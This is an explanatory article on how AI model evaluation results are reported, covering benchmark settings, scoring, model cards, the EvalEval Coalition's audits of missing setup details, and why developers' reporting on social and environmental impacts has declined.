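# Inconsistent reporting of AI model evaluations: its causes and its effects on research, use and oversight

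## What an evaluation report is and who relies on it

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests what the model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. People who test language models, the models behind chatbots, usually run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Different testers can apply the same benchmark to different models. An evaluation report is whatever the tester publishes about the score and how they got it. Reports range from one row in a table to many pages.

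Developers, academics and testing organisations publish thousands of such results, but they have no agreed rule on which details must accompany a score or where it must appear. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

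### From a question to a number in a table

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 science questions, called items, and publishes a score of 83. The tester may have used a whole benchmark or part of one, in English only or in several languages, from the current release or an old one. Some items go out of date. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a question about who is prime minister of Canada. If the items were public before the model's training, the developer may have trained the model on them, and a high score may reflect memory. A tester who tunes the prompts on the same items that produce the final score will also inflate that score. In *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation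 and Science suggests tuning on roughly 70 to 80 percent of the items and reporting results only on the rest. So a reader needs to know the benchmark's version, the number of items, and how the tester chose and divided them.

The tester then turns each item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt may contain only the question ("zero-shot"), worked examples followed by the question ("few-shot"), or an instruction to reason step by step. Developers vary the prompt format even between tests of the same model. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) gathered the scores for a version of the open model OLMo 2 into one table. The developers had given the model no worked examples on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, eight on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 15 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The label "few-shot" doesn't specify which examples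 the model saw, so only the full prompt is an adequate description.

Settings are the choices for a run that can change the model's score. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. An output limit cuts off long answers, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The tester may also allow several attempts, or tools such as web search. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation, partly because of how providers batch requests on their servers. Results can also differ materially when two companies serve nominally the same model with different limits on text length or at different numerical precision.

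Software also affects the run. A harness is the program that sends the items to the model, then collects and scores its answers. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps as an agent. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance by trying different prompts and settings, and a tester who makes little effort can badly underestimate the model. The reader therefore needs the exact model version, the provider, the settings and the software, plus some record of the configurations the tester tried and dropped.

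A program can mark multiple-choice questions by comparing letters, but free text is harder to mark. "One half", "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer, and a program that looks for an exact match will mark two of them wrong. Many testers instead use a second language model as a judge, but judges also make errors. If a judge misclassifies refusals, for instance, it can skew the results in one direction. ISED wants testers to publish the scoring formula or code, the judge's version and prompt, or the instructions to human markers, whichever applies, and to disclose how extensively humans checked the automatic marks.

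Evaluators then combine the results of repeated attempts into one score. If a model tries an item five times, gets it right once and gives the same wrong answer the other four times, it scores 0.2 by mean mark, 0 by majority vote and 1 by pass@5, which credits the item if any of five attempts succeeds. All three rules are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a report has to include the rule and the number of attempts.

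Averaging over items introduces sampling error. For 83 correct answers out of 100, ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89, roughly the range to expect if the tester had used a different set of similar questions. A standard formula gives about 79 to 92 for a model that scores 87, so the four-point difference could be due to chance. NIST analysed results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between items, often quantify the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

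The final table gives a model's name, a benchmark's name and a number. The benchmark's name may be imprecise. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces one such entry, a score of 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The score is actually accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller set, as listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A reader also needs to know who ran the test. Results are called first-party if the model's developer ran it and third-party if anyone else did.

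### Where results appear, and who reads them

Developers usually publish their results in a model report, which companies call a model card or system card and release with the model. They often repeat some of the results in a blog post. Academics put results in papers and appendices, and leaderboards rank many models. Dhar and colleagues found evaluation details spread across model reports, blog posts, papers, appendices and the description files in code repositories, with different terminology in each. The fullest record is the harness log, which holds every prompt, answer and mark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep it, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and an identifier for the exact code.

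The readers are just as varied. When NIST asked for comments on a new evaluation framework in August 2026, it wanted to hear from users of evaluation reports, including business decision-makers, procurement specialists, researchers and technical staff, according to a notice from the American National Standards Institute, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Researchers who want to rerun a test or build on it need its prompts, settings and scoring code, and preferably the score for each item.

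Buyers and ordinary users want to know whether the model will do what they need it to do. An employer who screens job applications with a model may care most about not rejecting strong candidates or about not passing weak ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the model makes each mistake. These readers need a plain account of what the test measured, in which languages and for what kind of user, and where the result stops applying.

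Officials need evidence about risks and need to know whether the tester has a stake in the result. Some of that evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons. Publishing the questions from such a test could itself do harm, so ISED distinguishes between what testers should tell the public, what they should share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what they should pass only to the developer. Its default is openness, but testers who withhold a dangerous dataset should still describe how it was built and validated.

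Reuel and colleagues checked these needs against practice by interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff (10, according to the paper's abstract). Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy staff asked whether they could rerun a result. Every policy interviewee wanted to know who had reported the score. The policy staff also had little time to piece technical details together, so Reuel and colleagues' system displays each record in two ways. A researcher sees a list of missing settings, while an official sees the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

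### Reproducibility, comparability and accountability

A result is reproducible if another person can rerun the evaluation from its description and get the same result within expected error. Two scores are comparable if a reader can attribute the difference between them to the models. A developer is accountable if outsiders can check its claims, challenge them and get an answer or a correction.

A score can be reproducible without being comparable to other scores, or the reverse. For example, company A might publish the prompts, settings and code behind its score of 83, for which it gave the model eight worked examples per question. Company B might publish the same kinds of material for its score of 87, for which it gave no examples. Anyone can reproduce both scores, but nobody can tell from them which model is better without knowing how B's model would have scored with eight examples. If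 a university runs both models on its own secret questions with the same prompt and settings, its two scores are comparable, but no outsider can reproduce them.

Accountability can be missing whether or not a developer discloses how it tests its models. If a reader finds a bug in a company's published scoring code and the company has no procedure for handling complaints, the wrong score may stay up. OLMo 2 comes close to this situation, because its developers publish their evaluation code but Dhar and colleagues found no process anywhere for challenging a score. They also often had to consult other papers and benchmark websites to learn which metric a score used. A developer that keeps a test secret can still be accountable if it lets an independent body inspect the test and corrects its claims when that body objects.

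All of this concerns the quality of the report, which is separate from the quality of the test. A tester can fully document a benchmark that has a faulty answer key, and a company can run a careful test designed by experts but publish only the score. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) made this distinction early, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They did not intend their documentation to prove that a dataset measures what it should, though they noted that it might contain enough information to expose one that does not. Reuel and colleagues attach the same caveat to their completeness score, which measures how much a report covers, not how rigorous the test was. But a reader who has only the score from a test cannot tell whether the test was careful, so even someone who cares only about good tests has a reason to want good reports.

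### Early proposals for better reporting

Gebru and colleagues borrowed the datasheet from the electronics industry, where every component comes with one listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed datasheets for the datasets that developers use to train and test models, with questions on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process because they wanted a dataset's creators to think while they wrote.

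Model cards followed in October 2018 and were presented at a conference in January 2019. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), researchers had until then compared models mainly by metrics computed over a whole test set. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) objected that such metrics can hide which people the errors affect. Their example was commercial face recognition, whose failures on darker-skinned women were discovered only after the systems were in use. They proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The quantitative section was to break results down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them. The intended readers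 included developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. The proposal did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that by 2025 the papers on model cards and datasheets had more than 2,000 citations each, and that Hugging Face, a large public platform for sharing models, had adopted model cards. The format did not always stay short. Dhar and colleagues describe OpenAI's system cards, such as the one for GPT-4o, as often very lengthy and complex, and think important readers underuse them for that reason.

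*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, April 2023) shows how a single score can hide where a system fails. Its example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. The same system would score much higher if tested only on light-skinned faces. Readers can find such patterns only if they have the result for each item, but Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis, from before the current generation of models, in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. They asked researchers to break scores down by relevant features, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, release every recorded result for every item, and publish the items' labels and annotations.

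### The EvalCards review

Dhar and colleagues reviewed this literature as groundwork for EvalCards, their proposed reporting framework. They started with seven well-known papers on evaluation and reporting, traced the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, and ran keyword searches in three databases of research papers. They included papers that identified a problem in evaluation reporting, examined the consequences of such a problem, or proposed a new practice, and excluded papers that only introduced a benchmark or method. That left 68 papers from 2018 to 2025. For each paper, they noted the shortcomings it described and the consequences for readers, then grouped these notes under three headings, with many papers under more than one.

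The paper's *reproducibility* heading covers gaps in method that stop others from repeating or verifying a result, such as a capability claim with no benchmark, a missing prompt or an unexplained metric. *Accessibility* covers barriers to finding and understanding results, such as scattered documents, dead links and jargon. *Accountability*, which was called "governance" in the first version of the paper, covers thin evidence about risks, formats that oversight bodies cannot compare across companies, and the lack of any way to make a complaint. Comparability has no heading of its own, but problems that reduce it appear under all three.

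Dhar and colleagues also explain why the older formats leave these gaps. Mitchell and colleagues wrote their guidance before general-purpose models became common, and it does not require a developer to tie each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. A datasheet describes a dataset, so it has no place for one model's results across many tests.

Dhar and colleagues had one author assign the papers to headings and two others review the assignments, settling disagreements by discussion, but they do not report how often the three agreed beforehand. Reuel and colleagues report high agreement in a preregistered review that kept 52 of 748 candidate papers and extracted 730 recommendations. The two papers raise much the same main concerns, which is somewhat reassuring, though Dhar is an author of both. The selection of papers is a larger limitation. Dhar and colleagues searched for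 papers about reporting problems, so the number of papers under a heading measures how much attention researchers have paid to a problem and is weak evidence of how many published scores it affects.

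## What published results leave out

The EvalEval Coalition, a volunteer network of people who study AI evaluation, has examined on a large scale how often published scores lack the details behind them, through two linked projects. One is a public store of evaluation results in a common format, which *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first of its kind. The other is Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues built on top of that store to show what is missing from each result.

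In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues used their system to audit 101,955 published results and found that nearly all of them lacked basic information needed to rerun the evaluation. That conclusion is mostly sound, but some of the audit's most striking figures depend heavily on how the coalition collected its data.

### How the audit worked

Some of the results came from the log files of three common harnesses: HELM (Stanford University), lm-eval-harness (the research group EleutherAI) and Inspect AI (the UK AI Security Institute). The coalition scraped others from leaderboards, and contributors submitted the rest directly. The results came from 30 organisations and covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. English-language benchmarks and the largest models are overrepresented.

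Sources use different names for the same model, metric or benchmark. One model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so the system matches each name to a standard list. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind by hand and found that the matches were correct for 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

The audit counts combinations of one model, one benchmark (or one part of it) and one metric. A single published record can contain several combinations. For example, a HELM record for OpenAI's GPT-4o gives scores on five benchmarks and their mean, so the system splits it into six entries. If two organisations report the same combination, it counts once. The 101,955 results reduce to 50,461 combinations.

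The audit requires at least the temperature and the output limit to rerun an ordinary test. For a test of an agent, it also requires the harness, the plan of steps that the agent's software follows, and the limits on the run. If any required field is empty, the system flags the combination.

The list omits the prompt, the number of worked examples, the random seed and the hardware, so a result can pass the check and still be impossible to rerun.

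Even so, 48,698 of the 50,461 combinations (96.5%) lacked enough documentation. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Only 11 of 213 results for GPT-5 included both, as did only 104 of 5,079 results for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Documentation varies somewhat between models. In an example from the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, 14 of one model's 39 results had enough.

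### Omitted by the tester, or lost on the way

A field in the corpus may be empty because the tester never published the setting, because the tester published it in an appendix or a log file and the coalition's software read only the leaderboard, or because the software read the right file but dropped the field. Reuel and colleagues regard the gaps as properties of the public record that would persist on any platform using the same sources. The EvalEval Coalition's website goes further. *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats every absent field as "a claim not made", and the coalition's introductory guide adds the word "deliberately". That is unfair to a tester who published the setting in a place the software didn't read.

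The GPT-4o record shows how this can happen. HELM saves a run's temperature and output limit in its run files, and the converter that Batzner and colleagues wrote for those files copies both. But the GPT-4o record came from a file of leaderboard scores and, as printed in the paper, has no generation settings and lists HELM's version as "unknown". Batzner and colleagues compared their own reruns with detailed run records that HELM's team had released for at least some benchmarks. The audit would flag the GPT-4o scores even if anyone could download the settings.

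Batzner and colleagues also describe 15 converters that contributors wrote for leaderboards and similar sources, and list what each one keeps. The converter for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that compares models' answers in pairs, keeps win rates and average answer length. The one for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, keeps the share of 500 tasks solved and some details about the submission. None of the 15 descriptions mentions temperature or an output limit. The descriptions are short, and many leaderboards probably don't publish those settings next to each score, so the converters may not have lost anything. But the corpus alone doesn't show whether the leaderboard or the converter left a setting out.

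One file format can also determine whether thousands of results pass the audit. Hugging Face accounts for 27,444 runs in the store, exactly 4,574 models times the six benchmarks on its Open LLM Leaderboard, one of which is MMLU-Pro. If all those runs entered the audit, they make up about 90% of its 5,079 MMLU-Pro results, and the 98% failure rate for that benchmark mostly reflects a single leaderboard. Adding a note with the leaderboard's settings to every row could have greatly lowered that rate.

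The audit also found that the plan and the limits were missing from every agent result, though this looks like an artefact of how the fields were defined. Inspect AI stores a "plan" and "limits" in its logs, and the converter for Inspect AI copies them, but agent leaderboards describe their setups in other ways. A tester could describe an agent thoroughly and still leave both fields empty.

Other flags are wrong because the June audit required temperature and output limit even when they don't affect the score. They have no effect when testers mark a multiple-choice item by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without having it write anything.

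All of these problems raise the 96.5% figure, and nobody has measured by how much. The sources are still partly responsible. A buyer reading a leaderboard has roughly the information that the converter had. If the temperature is in a log file that the leaderboard doesn't link to, the buyer is not much better off than if the tester had never recorded it.

### Developers' results and outsiders' results

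For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the corpus includes both a developer's result and a third party's. On average, the third-party results included 16.6% of the basic fields needed to rerun the evaluation, and the developers' results included 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that more information is missing when developers report on their own models.

The average of exactly zero is suspicious, because one developer disclosing the temperature for one of the 180 pairs would have raised it to about 0.3%. The corpus apparently contains no such setting from any developer in the comparison, even though some developers do disclose how they test. OLMo 2's developers, for example, publish their evaluation code. The first-party rows therefore probably came through a channel that doesn't include settings.

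The first-party rows may have come from LLM Stats, a website that gathers scores for many models, though this is a guess. Batzner and colleagues describe a converter for the site that keeps each score, a link to the source and "relationship metadata", which may record whether the tester was the developer. Their description lists no generation settings. Looking for the two settings in the developers' own reports for the 180 pairs would show whether the developers disclosed them. Until someone does this, the comparison is weak evidence that developers disclose less than outsiders do.

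First-party results are also a small part of the corpus. They made up only 27 of GPT-5's 213 results, and the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* gives a later count from the site that puts the first-party share at 8%. The audit's overall failure rate therefore mainly reflects reporting by leaderboards and independent testers, and is weak evidence about the reports that companies publish when they release a model.

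### Benchmark documentation and the 10.7% median

The audit scores each benchmark's documentation separately from the documentation of its results. The score is the average over 28 fields, including the benchmark's goal, scoring method, intended uses and known limitations. Most fields count as one if filled and zero if empty, and a few allow partial credit. The median score across 635 benchmarks was 10.7%.

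That is three of the 28 fields. Much of the information comes from a benchmark card, a description that a language model compiles from the benchmark's paper and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the corpus had a matching card, so the median is close to the typical score of a benchmark without one. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's record, the 64 with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%.

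The ceiling seems to be 93%, or 26 of 28 fields, because no benchmark in the corpus filled the other two: a link to a preregistered plan and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained. If the GPT-5 figures are typical, the mean for the whole corpus would be about 38%, and hardly any benchmark would be close to that mean.

The median therefore mostly reflects the coalition's lack of cards for two thirds of the benchmarks, not what the benchmarks' creators wrote. A benchmark with a long and careful paper would score about 11% until someone made a card for it. The cards can also err in the other direction, because the software that makes them checks whether their content is accurate but not whether it omits something more important.

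MMLU-Pro's documentation fills 26 of the 28 fields, but 98% of the results on the benchmark lack at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation. Good documentation from a benchmark's creators does not ensure that the people who run it document their runs.

### How often anyone else has reported the score

Only one party reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark in the audit. For the other 900 or so pairs, a reader could check one party's score against another's.

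Coverage is much better for popular benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models (41%) had results from at least two organisations, but only 12 had both a first-party and a third-party result. Most of the 166 therefore had results only from third parties.

The store does not include every published evaluation. If nobody has entered a developer's model report, its scores count as absent, and an independent result for the same model looks like the only one. Name matching also causes errors. Treating two names for one benchmark as separate benchmarks leaves a second report uncounted, while merging two different benchmarks adds a false one. Fuller collection could only raise the share of pairs already in the corpus that have several reports. But it would also add obscure benchmarks that only one party has run, so the overall percentage could rise or fall.

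The share of results that come only from the developer was 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. The safety figure offers limited reassurance because it covers only what people have put into the store. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* warns that undisclosed evaluations are "absent by definition", and that includes any dangerous-capability evaluation that a company runs privately.

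### Why the website now gives 78%

The Evaluation Cards website later reported that 78% of results leave at least one setup item undisclosed. The EvalEval Coalition had changed both the definition and the data, so the drop from 96.5% in June does not necessarily mean that disclosure improved. The coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives the new rules.

| | Audit of June 2026 | Later website |
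|---|---|---|
| Combinations counted | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| Randomness of the answers | Temperature | Temperature or a similar setting, unless the tester scored probabilities |
| Output length | Output limit | Any of four kinds of limit, with the same exception |
| Harness | Name, for agents only | Name and version, for all runs |
| Test set | Not required | The part used or the number of items |
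| Reasoning budget | Not required | Required if the run involved reasoning |
| Further items for agents | Plan and run limits | Context handling and number of attempts |
| Share with a gap | 96.5% | 78% |

The new definition has more items, but in important ways it is easier to satisfy. Any of several fields can now satisfy one item. Testers who score probabilities no longer need to give a temperature. If a record has no information on whether the run involved reasoning or an agent, the system skips the items specific to those runs, so it may check a sparse record against fewer items.

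The harness items may be even easier to pass. Under the store's format, contributors must give a harness name and version, entering "unknown" if they don't know the version. The website counts any filled-in field as disclosed, and its published definition makes no exception for "unknown". If the system accepts that entry, nearly every record passes on the harness version. The breakdown is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Of the results, 77% fail on output length and 76% on randomness, so the other six items add almost nothing to the total of 78%.

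Meanwhile, the number of combinations had grown to 2.7 times the June figure, and benchmark families (groups of related benchmarks) had increased from 62 to 93. One family, aiXamine, contains 311 benchmarks, about half as many as the June corpus. A few large contributions with complete settings could lower the failure rate even if no existing tester disclosed more.

The EvalEval Coalition could separate the effect of the new definition from that of the new data by applying the old definition to the new data, or the new definition to the June snapshot. Without such a calculation, the drop from 96.5% to 78% is not evidence that reporting has improved. The coalition's pages are also inconsistent, because it still tells researchers that only about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation, a figure that matches the June definition.

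### Fill rates in Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues measured the gaps in the underlying store, which in May 2026 contained about 230,000 evaluation runs on 22,235 models. The runs came in 31 formats, from harness logs to leaderboard files. For each format, they calculated how often a field was filled, then averaged the 31 rates.

| Field | Average fill rate over 31 formats |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
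| Link to the source or data | 96% |
| Identifier for the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

Batzner and colleagues report that, averaged across formats, 27% of rows identify the inference platform, the service that ran the model. But the platform is missing or "unknown" in 98% of all rows. In their breakdown, about 2,400 of the 230,000 runs, or 1%, have a named platform.

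Both figures can be right because they weight the data differently. Suppose a store has only two formats, one with 900 rows that never include the platform's name and one with 100 rows that always do. The name appears in 10% of all rows, but the average of the two formats' rates is 50% because the small format counts as much as the large one.

The real store is about as lopsided. AlphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research preprints, accounts for 162,616 runs, or 71% of the total. If its rows never name the platform, they dominate the count by row but have a weight of only about 3% in the average across the 31 formats. A few small formats that usually name the platform can then raise that average considerably.

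The row figure shows what to expect from a result picked at random from the store. The format figure is more useful for judging how many publishing formats have a place to record a setting at all. Neither figure is an estimate for all published evaluations, because the mix of results in the store depends on which sources people have converted so far.

Some details could also be lost when results are collected. Papers are a common source of evaluations, but their layouts vary and are hard for software to read. A table typically gives a model, a benchmark and a score, while the temperature appears in an appendix, if at all. Software that extracts only the table will miss the temperature.

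The temperature figures from the two projects also differ, at 23% in the store and about 6% in the June audit. Weighting probably explains part of the difference, since the audit counts combinations, not formats. The audit also covered only 101,955 results, fewer than alphaXiv's runs alone, so it must have left out much of what the store contained a month earlier.

### Where the counts agree

In each count, scores and names are almost always present, but the settings used to produce the scores are usually missing. The temperature or its equivalent is missing from 94% of combinations in the June audit and 76% in the later one, and from 77% of rows when each format in the store has equal weight. The result holds despite a change of definition, a large change in the data and a different method of averaging, so it is unlikely to come from any one of those choices.

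It could still come partly from the store, because all three counts use the store's data and share its collection errors. An independent check has to start from the documents themselves. Researchers have done this on a smaller scale for developers' reporting on social impacts and for three companies' reports on chemical and biological risks. The present counts support only the narrower claim that a person who finds a score in a leaderboard file or a public database will usually not find the settings with it. How often the tester disclosed the settings elsewhere remains unmeasured.

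## Why evaluation reporting gets low priority

Evaluation reports often omit the temperature and output limit, although a tester has to choose these settings, or accept the software's defaults, before a run can start. Recording them takes a few seconds, so difficulty can't be the reason. Possible causes include tight release schedules, staff costs, fear of bad publicity or lawsuits, a lack of good methods, and no agreed format. Another is that people reward a high score and hardly notice the documentation behind it.

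The evidence best supports the explanation that developers tend to report in detail when they expect to gain from it or when someone requires them to. But most of this evidence is about whether developers report on a topic at all, and little is about reports that leave out evaluation settings. The direct testimony comes from only ten interviews.

### Reporting on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, and several of the people behind Evaluation Cards also worked on it. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer tested both its own models and other people's.

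Volunteers with a background in AI research scored each report on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 for no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation fully. The rules were more lenient for environmental impact and financial costs, where a developer could get 1 just for naming its hardware or running time, because outsiders can make rough estimates from those. Pairs of volunteers scored 390 items independently and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

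Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, but these averages are not directly comparable because the study selected the two groups of sources differently. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for terms such as "bias", "toxic" and "carbon", and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A third-party paper was therefore included because it was about one of the seven topics, while a release report was included whatever it covered. The study also scored each release report on all seven topics, so a report that covered only bias got six zeros, whereas a third-party paper on bias apparently got no zero for ignoring carbon emissions.

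The study's tables allow a fairer comparison. The 0.77 average includes developers' later reports, and release reports alone average about 0.56. About two thirds of the marks for release reports are zeros, and the rest average about 1.7. Developers' later reports, which probably entered the data in a similar way to the outsiders' reports, average about 2. So when developers write about a topic, they score between 1.7 and 2, against 2.64 for outsiders. That is still lower, but the gap is about half its original size. Developers also leave these topics out strikingly often.

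Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for the provider, its country and the year. The gap persisted on six of the seven topics, and the seventh, labour, had no third-party results to compare. But the model can't correct for how they found the sources.

Release reports have also become less detailed over time. The table below combines the study's quarterly averages into years, except for 2025.

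| Release date | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2025, first quarter | 14 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 2025, second quarter | 22 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2025, third quarter | 11 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.66 |

Some of this decline could come from new developers who never reported much. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines across successive models from the same developer. Meta reported its bias evaluations well for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar trends.

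Reporting improved overall in the third quarter of 2025. The overall average more than doubled, bias reporting more than tripled, and privacy reporting rose from 0 to 0.64, but environmental reporting fell further and labour reporting stayed at zero. It is too early to call this a recovery because the quarter included only 11 models, so three or four detailed reports could account for most of the rise.

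### Environmental reporting as a test case

A developer might not report on a topic because it can't measure it or because it chooses not to report it. For most topics, it is hard to tell which reason applies, but environmental impact is a fairly good test because developers used to report it.

Environmental reporting has not improved along with the methods for measuring impact, which suggests that inability is not the main problem. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, describe how researchers went from estimating the energy used to train a model to measuring the energy used to answer queries, the water for cooling and the emissions from making the hardware. Yet among the 754 notable models they analysed, released between 2010 and early 2025, the share whose developers directly published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022 and then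 dropped sharply. This agrees with the social-impact study, although the two studies drew on different lists of models.

Individual companies' records also suggest that not reporting is a choice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of AI companies' openness, reports that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 for reporting environmental costs across eight releases, while Anthropic scored 0 on all nine of its releases. It is hard to think of a technical obstacle that would prevent Anthropic but not Meta from reporting these costs.

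A developer that rents its hardware may not be able to calculate its emissions exactly. Emissions depend on the local electricity supply, and one company employee told Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing power won't reveal where their data centres are. But the developer could still get a mark of 1 by naming the hardware. The 2025 averages imply that at least three quarters of that year's 47 releases didn't include even this. Rough estimates are feasible too. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimated the training emissions of models whose developers had disclosed them, and came within a factor of two for about 74%. A developer should be able to make a more accurate estimate from its own hardware records.

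The fall therefore looks deliberate, though the figures don't show the motive. A company may fear criticism of its emissions or want to hide from competitors how much computing power it used. Luccioni and colleagues link the reversal to the growth of commercial, proprietary models after ChatGPT, an explanation that fits both motives.

### Pressures inside companies

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people for 45 to 90 minutes each in September and October 2025. They describe the ten as representatives of model developers, but they list five people at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. They recruited people through their professional contacts, and under the interview guide, interviewers were to show the charts of declining reporting before asking what explained the decline. The answers are good evidence of what some insiders believe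 about motives, but they can't show how common each motive is.

A person who works on model design at a US company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias got reasonable consideration but was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another company employee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies reported nothing about it to avoid looking bad.

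Concern about reputation can also increase reporting. Half of the release reports covered sensitive content, but only a third covered bias. Interviewees explained that corporate customers worry about toxic output and that companies already treat it as a business risk. The difference may arise because users will see toxic output for themselves, so a company gains by showing that it checked. Few users can see a model's carbon emissions or a statistical bias across thousands of answers, so publishing these may only invite criticism.

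There is less evidence that legal fears discourage reporting. Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for developers who report in good faith, but the interviewees they quote mention regulation mainly as a reason to run evaluations. None of the quotations describes a company withholding a result on a lawyer's advice.

The transparency index also suggests that companies get weak rewards for transparency. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Companies generally published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. The five that belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs,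 sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation than consumers do.

The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That drop is weak evidence of a trend, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies.

Cost and staff time matter most when an evaluation still has to be designed. An interviewee at a non-profit cited a lack of research staff, and one at a company said new evaluation frameworks take a very long time to design. But cost doesn't explain how companies rank. IBM scored 95 out of 100, and Writer and AI21 Labs also scored well above Google and Meta despite having far smaller budgets. Cost also doesn't explain why a tester would leave out the sampling temperature when the evaluation software has already logged it.

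Tight release schedules are a plausible reason that evaluation reporting gets low priority, but there is little direct evidence for this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, that companies typically produce model reports on aggressive commercial schedules. They add that several teams may run and review the evaluations under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. They cite news reports and commentary for this, but didn't measure whether rushed releases have less detailed reports.

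The timing of some disclosures fits their account. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after its release, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large came roughly six to eighteen months late. Many customers had already chosen a model by then. The staff may have had no time before launch, but it is just as possible that nobody considered the work urgent. A better test would compare how complete reports are with the number of weeks between the end of training and release.

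A lack of good methods excuses some omissions more than others. Privacy is hard to evaluate, and 83% of release reports omitted it. The study's data include 465 marks for third-party evaluations of bias, many of them detailed, so one university interviewee overstated the problem in saying that there are no evaluations for bias because it depends so much on context. 92% of release reports omitted labour, but a developer doesn't need a benchmark to disclose how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what pay.

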